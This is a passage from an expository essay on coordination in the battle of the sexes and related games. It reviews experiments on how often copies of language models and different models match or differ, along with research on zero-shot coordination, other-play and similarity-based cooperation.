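If A starts out planning to yield, A takes one more step but still ends up insisting. Alaoui and colleagues prove that, if the favourite is worth enough more than the alternative, any player who keeps changing their mind this way will stop at their own favourite. A player who believes the other has stopped earlier can work this out and yield. To coordinate, the players only have to agree about which of them thinks further ahead, even if they are wrong. Exact copies that know they are copies can't coordinate this way, because neither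 has a reason to think the other stopped first.

In the experiment, 106 subjects had the label "high" and 43 had the label "low". The table shows how often they insisted on their own favourite. A meeting at the less-liked place always paid 50.

| Player's label | Opponent's label | Favourite pays 51 | Favourite pays 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 54% | 68% |
| High | Low | 35% | 37% |
| Low | Low | 53% | 60% |
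| Low | High | 63% | 60% |

High scorers were more willing to yield to low scorers, and the difference was statistically significant at both payoffs. The gap was larger when the favourite paid 70, as the model predicts, but not significantly so. Overall, coordination improved only slightly. At these rates, random pairs with different labels would meet 54% of the time when the favourite paid 51, compared with 50% for pairs with the same label. When it paid 70, they would meet 53% of the time, compared with 44% for two high scorers and 48% for two low scorers. The labels had more effect on where people met. At both payoffs, about 40% of pairs with different labels would meet at the low scorer's favourite, and about 15% or fewer at the high scorer's.

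High scorers might simply defer to low scorers, or treat the low scorer's favourite as a focal point. To test this, Alaoui and colleagues used another game in which one player had to insist and the other yield, but changed the payoffs so that players' reasoning would tend to stop at the option they liked less. In one version, the model predicts that high scorers will insist more against low scorers. They did, but only by 25% to 23%, which wasn't significant. In another version the difference was larger, 35% to 19%, but the model makes no prediction there because a further step of thought is worth the same whichever plan a player has. These results count against simple deference, but only weakly support the model's own explanation.

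The mechanism may also fail when meeting at the favourite place is worth far more than meeting at the less-liked one. The basic model assumes that a player who has worked out where the other stopped is certain about it. Suppose a high scorer thinks there is a 10% chance that the low scorer will yield. If meeting at the less-liked place is worth 50, yielding is worth 45 on average (90% of 50). If meeting at the favourite is worth more than 450, insisting is worth more than 45 on average, so both players insist and miss each other.

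## Language models that share a training origin

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts existing writing well, and then train it further to follow instructions. Two instances of one model have the same weights, so they are more alike than any two people. Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers trained them on much of the same text, so they are more like people with the same upbringing.

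Two instances of a language model with identical weights can give different answers to the same question. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. In the notation used earlier, the two instances have the same *f* and the same *x*, but each has its own randomness *r*.

### Picking, matching and differing

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often such instances agree. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city in the world", under three conditions. In the first, players only had to pick a valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward only if another player gave the same answer, and in the third, only if the other player gave a different one.

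The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States in November 2025 and assigned each to one condition. Each person received $1 and could earn another. In the same month, 16 models answered every question 50 times under each condition, in separate sessions with no memory of other answers. The researchers promised the models only "a reward", with no money at stake. The models were all from 2024 or 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

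The table shows agreement rates, averaged over the 12 questions.

| Players | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people did, but they were much worse at differing. When players had to name a different letter from their partner, 33% of the models' answers were "q". An instance that avoids the obvious letters is likely to choose the same unusual letter as its copy. People's answers varied more, and their most common letter, "a", made up only 7%.

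### Baseline and strategic similarity

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish two reasons why models agree. Primary monoculture is how similar their answers are when they have no reason to match or differ, and the picking condition measures it. Strategic monoculture is similarity that they adjust to suit the game, and the change from picking to matching or differing measures it. The distinction follows the one between primary salience and other kinds of salience in people.

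By this measure, the models match more often than people because their baseline agreement is higher. Copies agreed 44 percentage points more often than people when neither group was trying to match, and 41 points more often when both were. Trying to match raised agreement by 17 points among people and 14 among the models, although the models had less room to improve.

The models did use strategy, though. They answered "1" only 6% of the time when picking a positive number, but 79% of the time when trying to match. They seem to have used a rule, such as "take the smallest", instead of giving the first number that came up.

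Such rules help only if both players use the same one. For the letter question, 50% of the models' matching answers were "e", the most common letter in English text, and 46% were "a", the first letter of the alphabet. Two of these answers drawn at random would therefore match about 47% of the time. People did better, at about 54%, because 73% of them chose "a". A person and a model drawn at random would match only about 37% of the time.

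The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Copies of | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted well both when its copies had to match and when they had to differ. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less when they tried to match than when they picked an answer without trying to, perhaps because deliberation gave them more candidates. The instructions made almost no difference to Gemma 3, whose copies gave the same answer 93% of the time when they had to differ. Models that write out their reasoning before answering matched about as often as the others but were better at differing.

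Comparing copies of a model with pairs of different models shows how much depends on having the same weights. The different models matched 19 points less often, but they also collided 18 points less often when they had to differ. They still agreed far more than people did in every condition. Ballestero and colleagues point to similar training data and design as likely reasons, but the experiment can't separate these from other causes, such as similar methods of training models to be helpful assistants. Some of the different models are also closely related. For example, three of DeepSeek's four models are Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further.

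The researchers tried to make copies less alike by giving them personas. They drew 50 of their human subjects at random and told each copy to answer as a person of one subject's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. This brought the results closer to those of people, but copies were still significantly worse than people at giving different answers. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

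### How much depends on the random draws

Copies that receive the same question can fail to match only because they draw different random numbers. The failures in the matching condition, 28% on average, are therefore not evidence that identical reasoning leads to different conclusions. Ballestero and colleagues note that deterministic copies with the same message would always match, as in the penny games.

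Users can adjust the randomness of a model's word choices with a setting called temperature. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model's next word is "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "Tokyo" with probability 0.4 when *T* is 1. Two copies agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and agreement rises to 57%. At *T* = 2, they become 0.55 and 0.45, and agreement falls to just over 50%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability that both copies say "Paris" approaches 1. A model that reasons in writing first makes thousands of these random choices before it answers, so a small early difference can lead two copies to different cities.

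Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allowed. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three conditions, which helped copies match but made them worse at differing. The highest temperature lowered agreement, though not significantly. At both extremes, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

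The models had difficulty differing even though they could list plenty of possible answers. In a separate test, each model listed 100 valid answers to a question, or all of them for letters and months, and then had to choose one from its list at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they had only been told to differ. Uniform draws from identical lists would have agreed about 2% of the time, so the models still weren't choosing uniformly. Giving the copies different procedures was more effective than having both try to randomise. When one copy chose from a list and the other simply tried to differ, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as two people did.

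The copies in this experiment differed 73% of the time because most questions had many possible answers. They would do worse in a game with only two options, such as insisting and yielding, where independent copies with the same input differ at most half the time.

### Does it help to know that the other player is a copy?

In the main experiment, the instructions described the other player as "another LLM" (a large language model). One variation described it as a person using "an identical copy of you", and another simply as a person. An instance that knows about its copy has the information it needs to reason superrationally. In the penny games, such reasoning favoured a definite rule when the players aimed to match and a coin toss when they aimed to differ.

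The models' written reasoning also moved in this direction. Ballestero and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the explanations into categories. When the instructions mentioned a copy, more of the explanations in the matching condition involved searching for a uniquely fitting answer, and fewer involved considering what would come to the other player's mind. In the differing condition, more of them mentioned randomising.

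The answers themselves hardly changed. Agreement rose by 1.7 points when copies tried to match and fell by 2.0 points when they tried to differ, but neither change was statistically significant. Telling the models that they faced a person made no significant difference either. The one exception was models that don't reason in writing before answering, which became significantly better at differing when told that they faced a copy.

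One possible explanation is that a model can write "I should randomise" without being able to do it well. Similarly, in the main experiment, the share of explanations that used a fitting strategy was 68 points higher when models tried to match than when they were picking, but agreement rose by only 14 points. So a sound explanation from a model is weak evidence that it will coordinate.

### Finding the same clue as people

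Open questions leave each player to think of the options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used fixed lists instead, which allowed models to be compared with people who had answered the same questions. The human answers came from an experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published by Bardsley and colleagues in 2010. Each city had 14 lists, and people had to pick an option, guess what somebody else picked, or match a partner.

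The main comparison used seven models from 2024 and 2025: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. Aharon and colleagues then pooled the answers, so the results mostly reflect pairs of different models.

As in the other experiment, the models agreed more than people when just picking, and this advantage shrank when the players had to guess or match. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam lists, but people were clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Three lists account for the largest gaps:

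- **Times of the week.** Most people trying to match chose Saturday night from a list that also included Monday morning and Friday lunchtime. The models split mainly between two options.
- **Places.** People favoured Florida over Colorado, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models tended to take whichever option came first.
- **Prizes.** People chose "win money" and matched 87% of the time. The models most often chose "win chocolate" and matched 54% of the time, slightly less than the 56% they managed when they were only picking.

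Two instances can both follow the rule "take the first option" and still fail to match. The order of the options varied, so "the first", like a self-referring label, could mean Florida to one instance and Nevada to another.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss with low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option anyway. Longer reasoning could also turn up clues that few people would use. When the instructions said that the partner came from Nottingham, the model often picked 1978 from a list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. When people guessed what somebody else had picked, their most common answer was 2000. Without the Nottingham hint, many models chose 1979 from the same list because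 it was the only prime number.

A hint about shared culture usually worked better than extra reasoning. When told to think like a person from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and matched 95% of the time. The hint didn't help with the list of places, where the models did better when told to choose the option most unlike the others. That led nearly all of them to Ontario, the only Canadian province. They then matched 57% of the time, about as often as people, but on a different answer.

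Models of one family agreed more than models from different families, because their answers were less varied. Aharon and colleagues multiply the agreement rate by the number of options, so that a score of 1 means chance. When players tried to match, the scores were:

| | Amsterdam lists | Nottingham lists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |

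(The accompanying text says that people still beat every family on the Nottingham lists, which doesn't fit the figure for Llama.)

Agreement within a model family doesn't carry over to people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, the matching score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam lists and 0.87 on the Nottingham lists. A shared training origin can give models focal points that people don't share, even though the models learned from human writing.

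### A bargaining game with mixed interests

All these players wanted the same thing, so none of them had to give way. Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which players do have to give way. Two players each have a position on a nine-by-nine board with several discs. Without communicating, each player decides who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it.

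Every disc is therefore a small battle of the sexes. Both players want to agree on an owner, but each would rather be the owner. They can use the board to coordinate by giving each disc to whoever is closer. Two copies that see the same board and follow this rule will agree on every disc that is closer to one of them, even though they have different roles.

The experiment, however, matched a model or a simple strategy with the choices of 93 students whom Mizrahi and colleagues had studied in 2020, so it didn't pair copies. The table gives total payoffs over the games for each model or strategy.

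| First player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| The language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disc to the closer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The model did better for both sides than a person did, and nearly as well as a player who always followed the clue. It could have earned more by claiming everything, because the students gave up many of the discs. But when both players claim everything, each loses 20.8.

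The size of the model mattered more than how long it reasoned. The students' payoff averaged 32.0 against the larger GPT-oss model and 18.8 against the smaller one, while each model earned about 28.5. Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably raise either side's payoff. These results suggest that a larger model can recognise a division that people find natural and accept its share. They don't show what two copies would do without such a clue.

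### Playing the battle of the sexes itself

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play the game for ten rounds. When both players chose the same option, one received a payoff of 10 and the other 7. After each round, each player saw the other's choice. The models were GPT-4, two of its predecessors, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2022 or 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

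The researchers first tested many kinds of two-player game and scored each model by the percentage it earned of its maximum possible payoff. GPT-4 scored 99% in games where one outcome was best for both players, but only 80% in the family of games that includes the battle of the sexes.

They then paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so they chose the same option only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35, whereas each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had alternated too. Changing the order of the options, their names, the currency or the story made no difference. When the researchers changed the payoffs to make the other option GPT-4's favourite, it chose that one every time.

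GPT-4 had noticed the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. When it only watched two other players play the same game, it predicted correctly from the third. It coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which also helped when it played against people.

GPT-4 failed to adapt to a different kind of player. Two players who behaved this way would fail to coordinate in every round, but GPT-4's behaviour depended on its opponent. It occasionally gave way to one of its predecessors, which usually insisted on its own preferred option.

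*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing copies, because one model plays both roles. It used the same payoffs and ten rounds. In February 2025 the researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (GPT-4 in their list of models) in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Each player was assigned a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality and didn't know the other's.

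The first round is the most informative for players without a shared history. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose the same option from the start, while copies of the other three models tended to choose different ones. All four improved over the ten rounds, but by different amounts:

| Copies of | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fairly well coordinated | Almost always met |
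| GPT-4o | Mostly missed | Moderately coordinated |
| Mistral Large | Mostly missed | Still missed somewhat more often than they met |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly missed | Largely uncoordinated |

The options had fixed labels, so copies could have coordinated immediately by following one policy such as "always take Option A". Three of the models mostly failed to coordinate, which suggests that their copies were responding to their different roles. The random draws may also have contributed. The models ran at different temperatures, from 0.3 for Mistral Large to 1.0 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is hard to attribute the differences in results to the models alone.

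Coordination dropped sharply when players were assigned a selfish personality. We would expect this if "selfish" makes each copy insist on its own favourite, because copies following the same instruction would then choose different places. But since every player had a personality, the averages don't show how the models behave without one. Language also mattered, and all four models coordinated best in French. Each model's weights were the same in every language, so this difference came from the input.

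The models may also have known the game. When Buscemi and colleagues asked them, the models could explain classic games and their best strategies, and they recognised a prisoner's dilemma disguised as a story about plane crash survivors. In the battle of the sexes, this knowledge wouldn't settle where to go, because textbooks list meeting at either place as an equilibrium without recommending one.

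### Tests with newer models

An experiment with a single payoff table can't always show whether a model is following the payoffs or the labels, because a player who prefers Option A could be choosing it for its payoff or just its letter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) therefore includes a second version of the game that swaps the payoffs, so that Option A becomes the other player's favourite. A player who follows the label still chooses Option A, while one who follows the payoffs switches to Option B. Copies of a model coordinate if they follow the label, since both choose Option A, but fail if each chooses the option it prefers.

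*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested two models from this year, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and older models whose weights are public. Each model played against itself in seven kinds of game, with two to ten actions to choose from. Both newer models beat the Nash benchmark in almost every case. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00, which represents the best joint outcome, in five of the seven kinds.

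GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds of game, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, and the battle of the sexes. In all three, what is best for one player isn't best for the other. The models with public weights had mixed results in the battle of the sexes, and some scored well below zero. The number of actions made little difference, so for GPT-5.6 Luna at least, conflicting interests seem to be a bigger obstacle than having many options.

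## What a total lack of coordination would mean

If two copies of a language model keep going to different places, they may both be following the rule "go to my favourite" without exception. You can then predict each copy's choice exactly from the other's, so it isn't clear that they lack coordination entirely. We can define a total lack of coordination in several ways, but each definition gives a strange answer in some simple case.

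### Independent choices can always match

Two choices are statistically independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose A and B each run a one-line program that always prints "Opera". They always meet, yet their choices are independent, because the probability that both print "Opera" is 1, which equals 1 × 1. If each program instead always prints its own player's favourite, the choices are still independent, but the players never meet. If A goes to Opera with probability *a* and B independently with probability *b*, they meet with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which can be anything from 0 to 1.

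The players' choices can also depend on each other completely without helping them. For example, if both see the same coin flip and follow the rule "insist on heads, yield on tails", they always both insist or both yield, so they never coordinate.

Whether two choices are independent also depends on what we treat as random. Suppose a factory makes programs in pairs and tosses a coin to decide whether both programs in a pair will always print "Opera" or always print "Football". For someone who hasn't read the code, the choices are dependent, because running A's program shows what B's will print. Someone who has read the code already knows what B's program will print, so running A's adds no information and the choices are independent.

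### The chance rate depends on how we count

We could call players uncoordinated if they meet only as often as chance would predict, but that rate depends on how the options are listed. If the list is "opera, football", players who pick at random meet half the time. If the list for the same evening is "opera stalls, opera balcony, football", each player goes to the opera house with probability 2/3, so the two end up in the same building with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9.

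We could instead calculate the chance rate from how often each player goes to each place. In the mixed equilibrium, A goes to Opera two-thirds of the time and B one-third, so this chance rate is 4/9, which is also the rate at which they meet. By this measure they have no coordination, though by the first measure they do worse than chance. But this definition has the same problem as independence, because two players who always go to Opera have a chance rate of 100% and so also count as having no coordination.

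An observer would also have to watch about 630 evenings to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 4/9 from one of 1/2 at the 5% significance level.

### Players with nothing in common

A stricter definition would require that A's and B's choices have no common cause. This would rule out almost everyone who could play the game, because both players have to understand its rules. If they both learned English, they can both go to the place whose name comes first alphabetically. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that even this depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

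Players who share only a language can still follow the alphabetical rule, and if they both do, they always meet. This is a reason not to ignore the language and count only closer connections, such as shared code.

The definition also includes some players who agree reliably. Two civilisations that have never been in contact could each build a calculator, and both calculators would give the same answer to Hofstadter's division problem. The calculators have no common ancestor, but their answers match because both divide correctly. Two players can agree in the same way if their methods turn the choice of a place into a calculation of this kind.

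### The mixed equilibrium needs matching beliefs

The mixed equilibrium requires the players' beliefs to match exactly, so it may not be a good standard for uncoordinated play, even though the players choose independently and don't use the names of the places.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) calls the probabilities a player assigns to the other's actions a conjecture. It shows that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows which game they are playing, that the other is rational, and what the other's conjecture is. With three or more players, the conditions are stronger and include a common prior. The equilibrium is in the players' beliefs, so neither player has to choose at random.

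Suppose A believes that B will go to Opera with probability 1/3. Since A knows that B is rational and thinks B might go to either place, A must also think that either place could be B's best choice, given what B believes about A. This is possible only if B is indifferent, so B must believe that A will go to Opera with probability exactly 2/3. If B believed the probability was 0.7, B would do better at Opera. A would know this and expect B there for certain, rather than with probability 1/3.

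Copies can have matching conjectures because their shared code can contain both numbers. Two strangers would need to get the numbers from another source, such as long experience of how people play the game.

Players whose beliefs don't match can still produce the same statistics as the mixed equilibrium. Suppose A's and B's conjectures are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A insists if A's conjecture about B is above 1/3, and B insists if B's conjecture about A is below 2/3. Each therefore insists with probability 2/3, and they meet 4/9 of the time. An observer who only counts meetings couldn't tell these players from two whose beliefs match perfectly. But if both conjectures always fall between 1/3 and 2/3, both players always insist and never meet.

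### Taking away the names

We could also call players uncoordinated if they ignore the names of their options, so that renaming the options for one of them changes nothing. But they could still use the payoffs.

Researchers have studied this case in software agents. Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which a program plays both parts and learns from the results. The two parts adapt to each other and may develop conventions that no outsider would understand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examines how such agents do with a partner they have never met. In zero-shot coordination, designers agree on a training method but train their agents separately, then pair them with no chance to adjust. Researchers call the pair's score cross-play.

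In the simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but separate training runs settle on different ones. If the levers have no names, a player can only choose among the nine at random, which scores 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a unique payoff, so both players should pull it.

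Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, finds this lever as follows:

1. List the game's symmetries, the renamings that leave the game unchanged. Here these are all the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers.
2. In every practice game, give each agent its own randomly chosen renaming.
3. Reward the agents for their joint score as usual.

If an agent learns to pull "lever 3", its partner's lever 3 is usually a different lever. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every renaming, so both agents learn to use it. An agent trained by self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever, because it can always get 1 when it plays with itself.

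Other-play is for players who share one reward. If A and B pooled their payoffs, each would get 3/2 wherever they met, and a renaming could swap the two places. Under other-play, they would then meet with probability 1/2 on a single evening, whatever rule they learned. But if they could also meet at a café worth 0.8 to each, the café would be like the 0.9 lever, and they would always meet there.

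Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. The card colours are interchangeable, so the renamings shuffle them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
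|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play on a card game coordinated almost perfectly with their own training partners, but hardly at all with agents trained separately by the same method. In one mismatched pair, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

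People also did better with other-play agents. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. This was a small test, but the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two.

### One learning procedure, two conventions

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method two designers could agree on. But in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that Hu and colleagues' proof assumes the method has only one best solution. If it has several, separate training runs can reach different ones.

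To show this, they defined the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same game with the names randomly changed, trains a pair of agents on it and keeps one. The kept agents then play the original game together. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm, but not on names.

Their counterexample is Crawford and Haller's two-round game, in which two players each choose one of two levers and lose 1 each time they fail to coordinate. If they succeed in the first round, both can repeat their choices or both can switch. Other-play gives these two conventions the same score, so agents trained with it may learn either.

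Two agents with the same convention get a total of 1/2 on average, and two with different conventions get −1/2. If each training run is equally likely to produce either convention, the average over pairs is 0, no better than choosing at random in both rounds. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, other-play produced both conventions, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

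The designers shared the whole learning procedure, but its random draws still led their agents to incompatible rules.

Treutlein and colleagues solved the problem with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 candidate policies and keeps the one that scores highest. The scores come from a neural network that both designers fill with the same random numbers. Before scoring, the method replaces each lever's name with a number that records when the lever first appeared, so two pulls of the same lever become "0, 0" and a switch becomes "0, 1". The network can then distinguish repeating from switching, whatever each designer calls the levers. With enough candidates, agents from separate runs coordinated almost as well as possible.

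Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for their problem, and argue that the problem is therefore the wrong one. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary conventions, but the method relies on one, a shared random scoring network.

Removing the agents' names can also leave their roles in place, as a second game shows. One agent has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes it from the other. If they fail to match at first, the best policies have one particular agent change levers while the other stays put. Treutlein and colleagues think this choice of agent is arbitrary and would prefer both agents to keep choosing at random. But random choice scores lower, so a method that maximises the score won't learn it.

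They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. For example, "repeat what worked" sounds like an idea and "use seed 17" like a detail, but either instruction determines which of two equally good conventions the agents follow.

### What later work has changed

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. Later methods try to do without one. Hu and colleagues had tried level-k reasoning in Hanabi, training each agent to respond to one that reasons one step less, but this didn't lead to good cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

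*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) broadens the definition of a symmetry beyond renamings to include other changes to a policy that keep its expected score about the same. The researchers learned 11 such transformations for Hanabi. Applying them to trained policies lowered the average other-play score only from 23.59 to 23.34. A player could therefore treat many more conventions as interchangeable than renamings alone would suggest.

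*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies ordinary training that doesn't use any symmetries. The method rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training, then has them take their most probable action afterwards. These agents tend to treat interchangeable options alike, which can greatly improve cross-play between runs with different seeds. In some games, though, the method can't find the best policy of this kind.

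Agents that are language models can also use the meanings of words as clues. Hayler and colleagues tested a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without penalty, but they haven't agreed what it means. She can also remove the wall between them, for a penalty of 5, so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The conventions "light means cat" and "light means dog" would each earn 10, but without a convention the best plan is to remove the wall and earn 5.

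The models often invented a convention instead. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "light means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, found "light means dog" equally natural.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance made it do worse. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. If its idea of a natural convention had been consistent, its copy could have used the same one. Ballestero and colleagues found that a similar hint made hardly any difference to how often copies matched or differed. Neither result suggests that current models can reliably use the knowledge that they are copies to meet.

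Hayler and colleagues also removed the shared names. In their lever game, five levers pay the same, and each player sees them in a private random order that stays fixed for ten rounds. Players who guessed every time would match in two of the ten rounds on average. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast matched in 6.1 rounds and copies of GPT-5.2 in 7.2. Guessing until the first match and then repeating that choice would give 6.4, so a shared history can make up for most of the loss from having no shared names.

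The researchers then gave both players a short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. In the animal game, copies of both models removed the wall every time. But in a ten-round version they kept taking the safe option and never formed a convention, so their scores fell from 96 (Grok) and 83 (GPT-5.2) to 50. In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge that might collapse if both stayed on it. Copies of Grok failed in 30% of games with the text, compared with 14% without it, because neither player was supposed to assume a role and each could wait for the other to go first.

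### How similar is similar enough?

The definitions so far are based on the players' choices or on what the players share. We could instead say that players lack coordination if neither one's choice depends on how the other reasons. To test this, we would have to ask what B would have done if A had reached a different conclusion.

For exact copies, the answer depends on how we imagine A reaching a different conclusion. A causal reasoner imagines only A's conclusion changing, while Hofstadter's superrational player imagines both copies' conclusions changing. Neither can happen, because a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, and we can't tell from the code which way of imagining it is right.

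For near-copies, we also need to know how similar they are. If two programs differ only on an input that almost never occurs, we would expect their choices to be almost perfectly linked. But comparing their code can be misleading, because a few extra spaces that don't affect a program's behavior make Howard's text comparison fail, and changing one word from "insist" to "yield" can reverse a choice. No generally accepted measure captures the kind of similarity that matters.

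*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) shows what players could do if they had such a measure. Two people each submit a policy to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each policy receives an imperfect numerical measure of how different the two policies are, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

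If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers their threshold by a small amount ε:

- The gap between the thresholds also grows by ε, so this player's policy now defects with probability 2ε. Each defection gains the player 1, for an expected gain of 2ε.
- The other policy also sees a larger difference, and defects with probability ε. Each of these defections costs the player 3, for an expected loss of 3ε.

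The player loses ε overall, so neither player wants to lower their threshold. This works even if the policies aren't exact copies, as long as they cooperate less as the measured difference grows.

By a more general theorem, any pair of strategies can be an equilibrium under a suitable measure of difference if it gives each player at least as much as they could get when the other tries to keep their payoff as low as possible. In the battle of the sexes, that amount is 2/3. Tossing separate fair coins gives each player 3/4, so it can be an equilibrium. If one player submits a different policy, the measure registers the difference, and the other player's policy switches to a strategy that holds the first player to 2/3. Without this response, fair coins would not be an equilibrium, because a player could get 1 by always choosing their preferred option.

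Always meeting at Opera can be an equilibrium, and so can always meeting at Football. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium is unique and treats the players equally. One condition is that each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The battle of the sexes doesn't meet this condition, because A gains from going to Opera only if B is there too. A measure of similarity can therefore give A and B a reason to keep to a rule without determining which rule they choose.

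Policies don't automatically learn to use the measure either. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning to respond to each other, they usually ended up defecting. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

Without such a measure, players have to estimate how closely their choices are linked. A needs to estimate how likely B is to insist if A insists, and how likely B is to insist if A yields. A will make only one of these choices, so A can never check the estimate for the other. Some people who study evidential reasoning therefore argue that there is no fact about how correlated two agents are, apart from what the agents believe about it.

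For example, if two copies can only insist or yield, and each believes that the other will match any change of rule, both toss fair coins and have an expected payoff of 3/4. Copies that each believe the other's rule is fixed can instead settle on insisting with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. This second pair does worse but can't tell from what it observes, because each copy sees the other insist two-thirds of the time, as expected. They could discover their mistake only by changing their rule, and their belief gives them no reason to try.

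One reply is that a player can test the method behind an estimate, even if it can't test the estimate itself. A can use the same method to predict other programs or to play other games, and trust it more if it does well. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that where evidence can bring agents' estimates together, evidential reasoners will seek it in a fairly commonsense way and will even give something up to get it. This helps near-copies agree about how closely they are linked. But a method that predicts well elsewhere could still be wrong about the choice A doesn't make.

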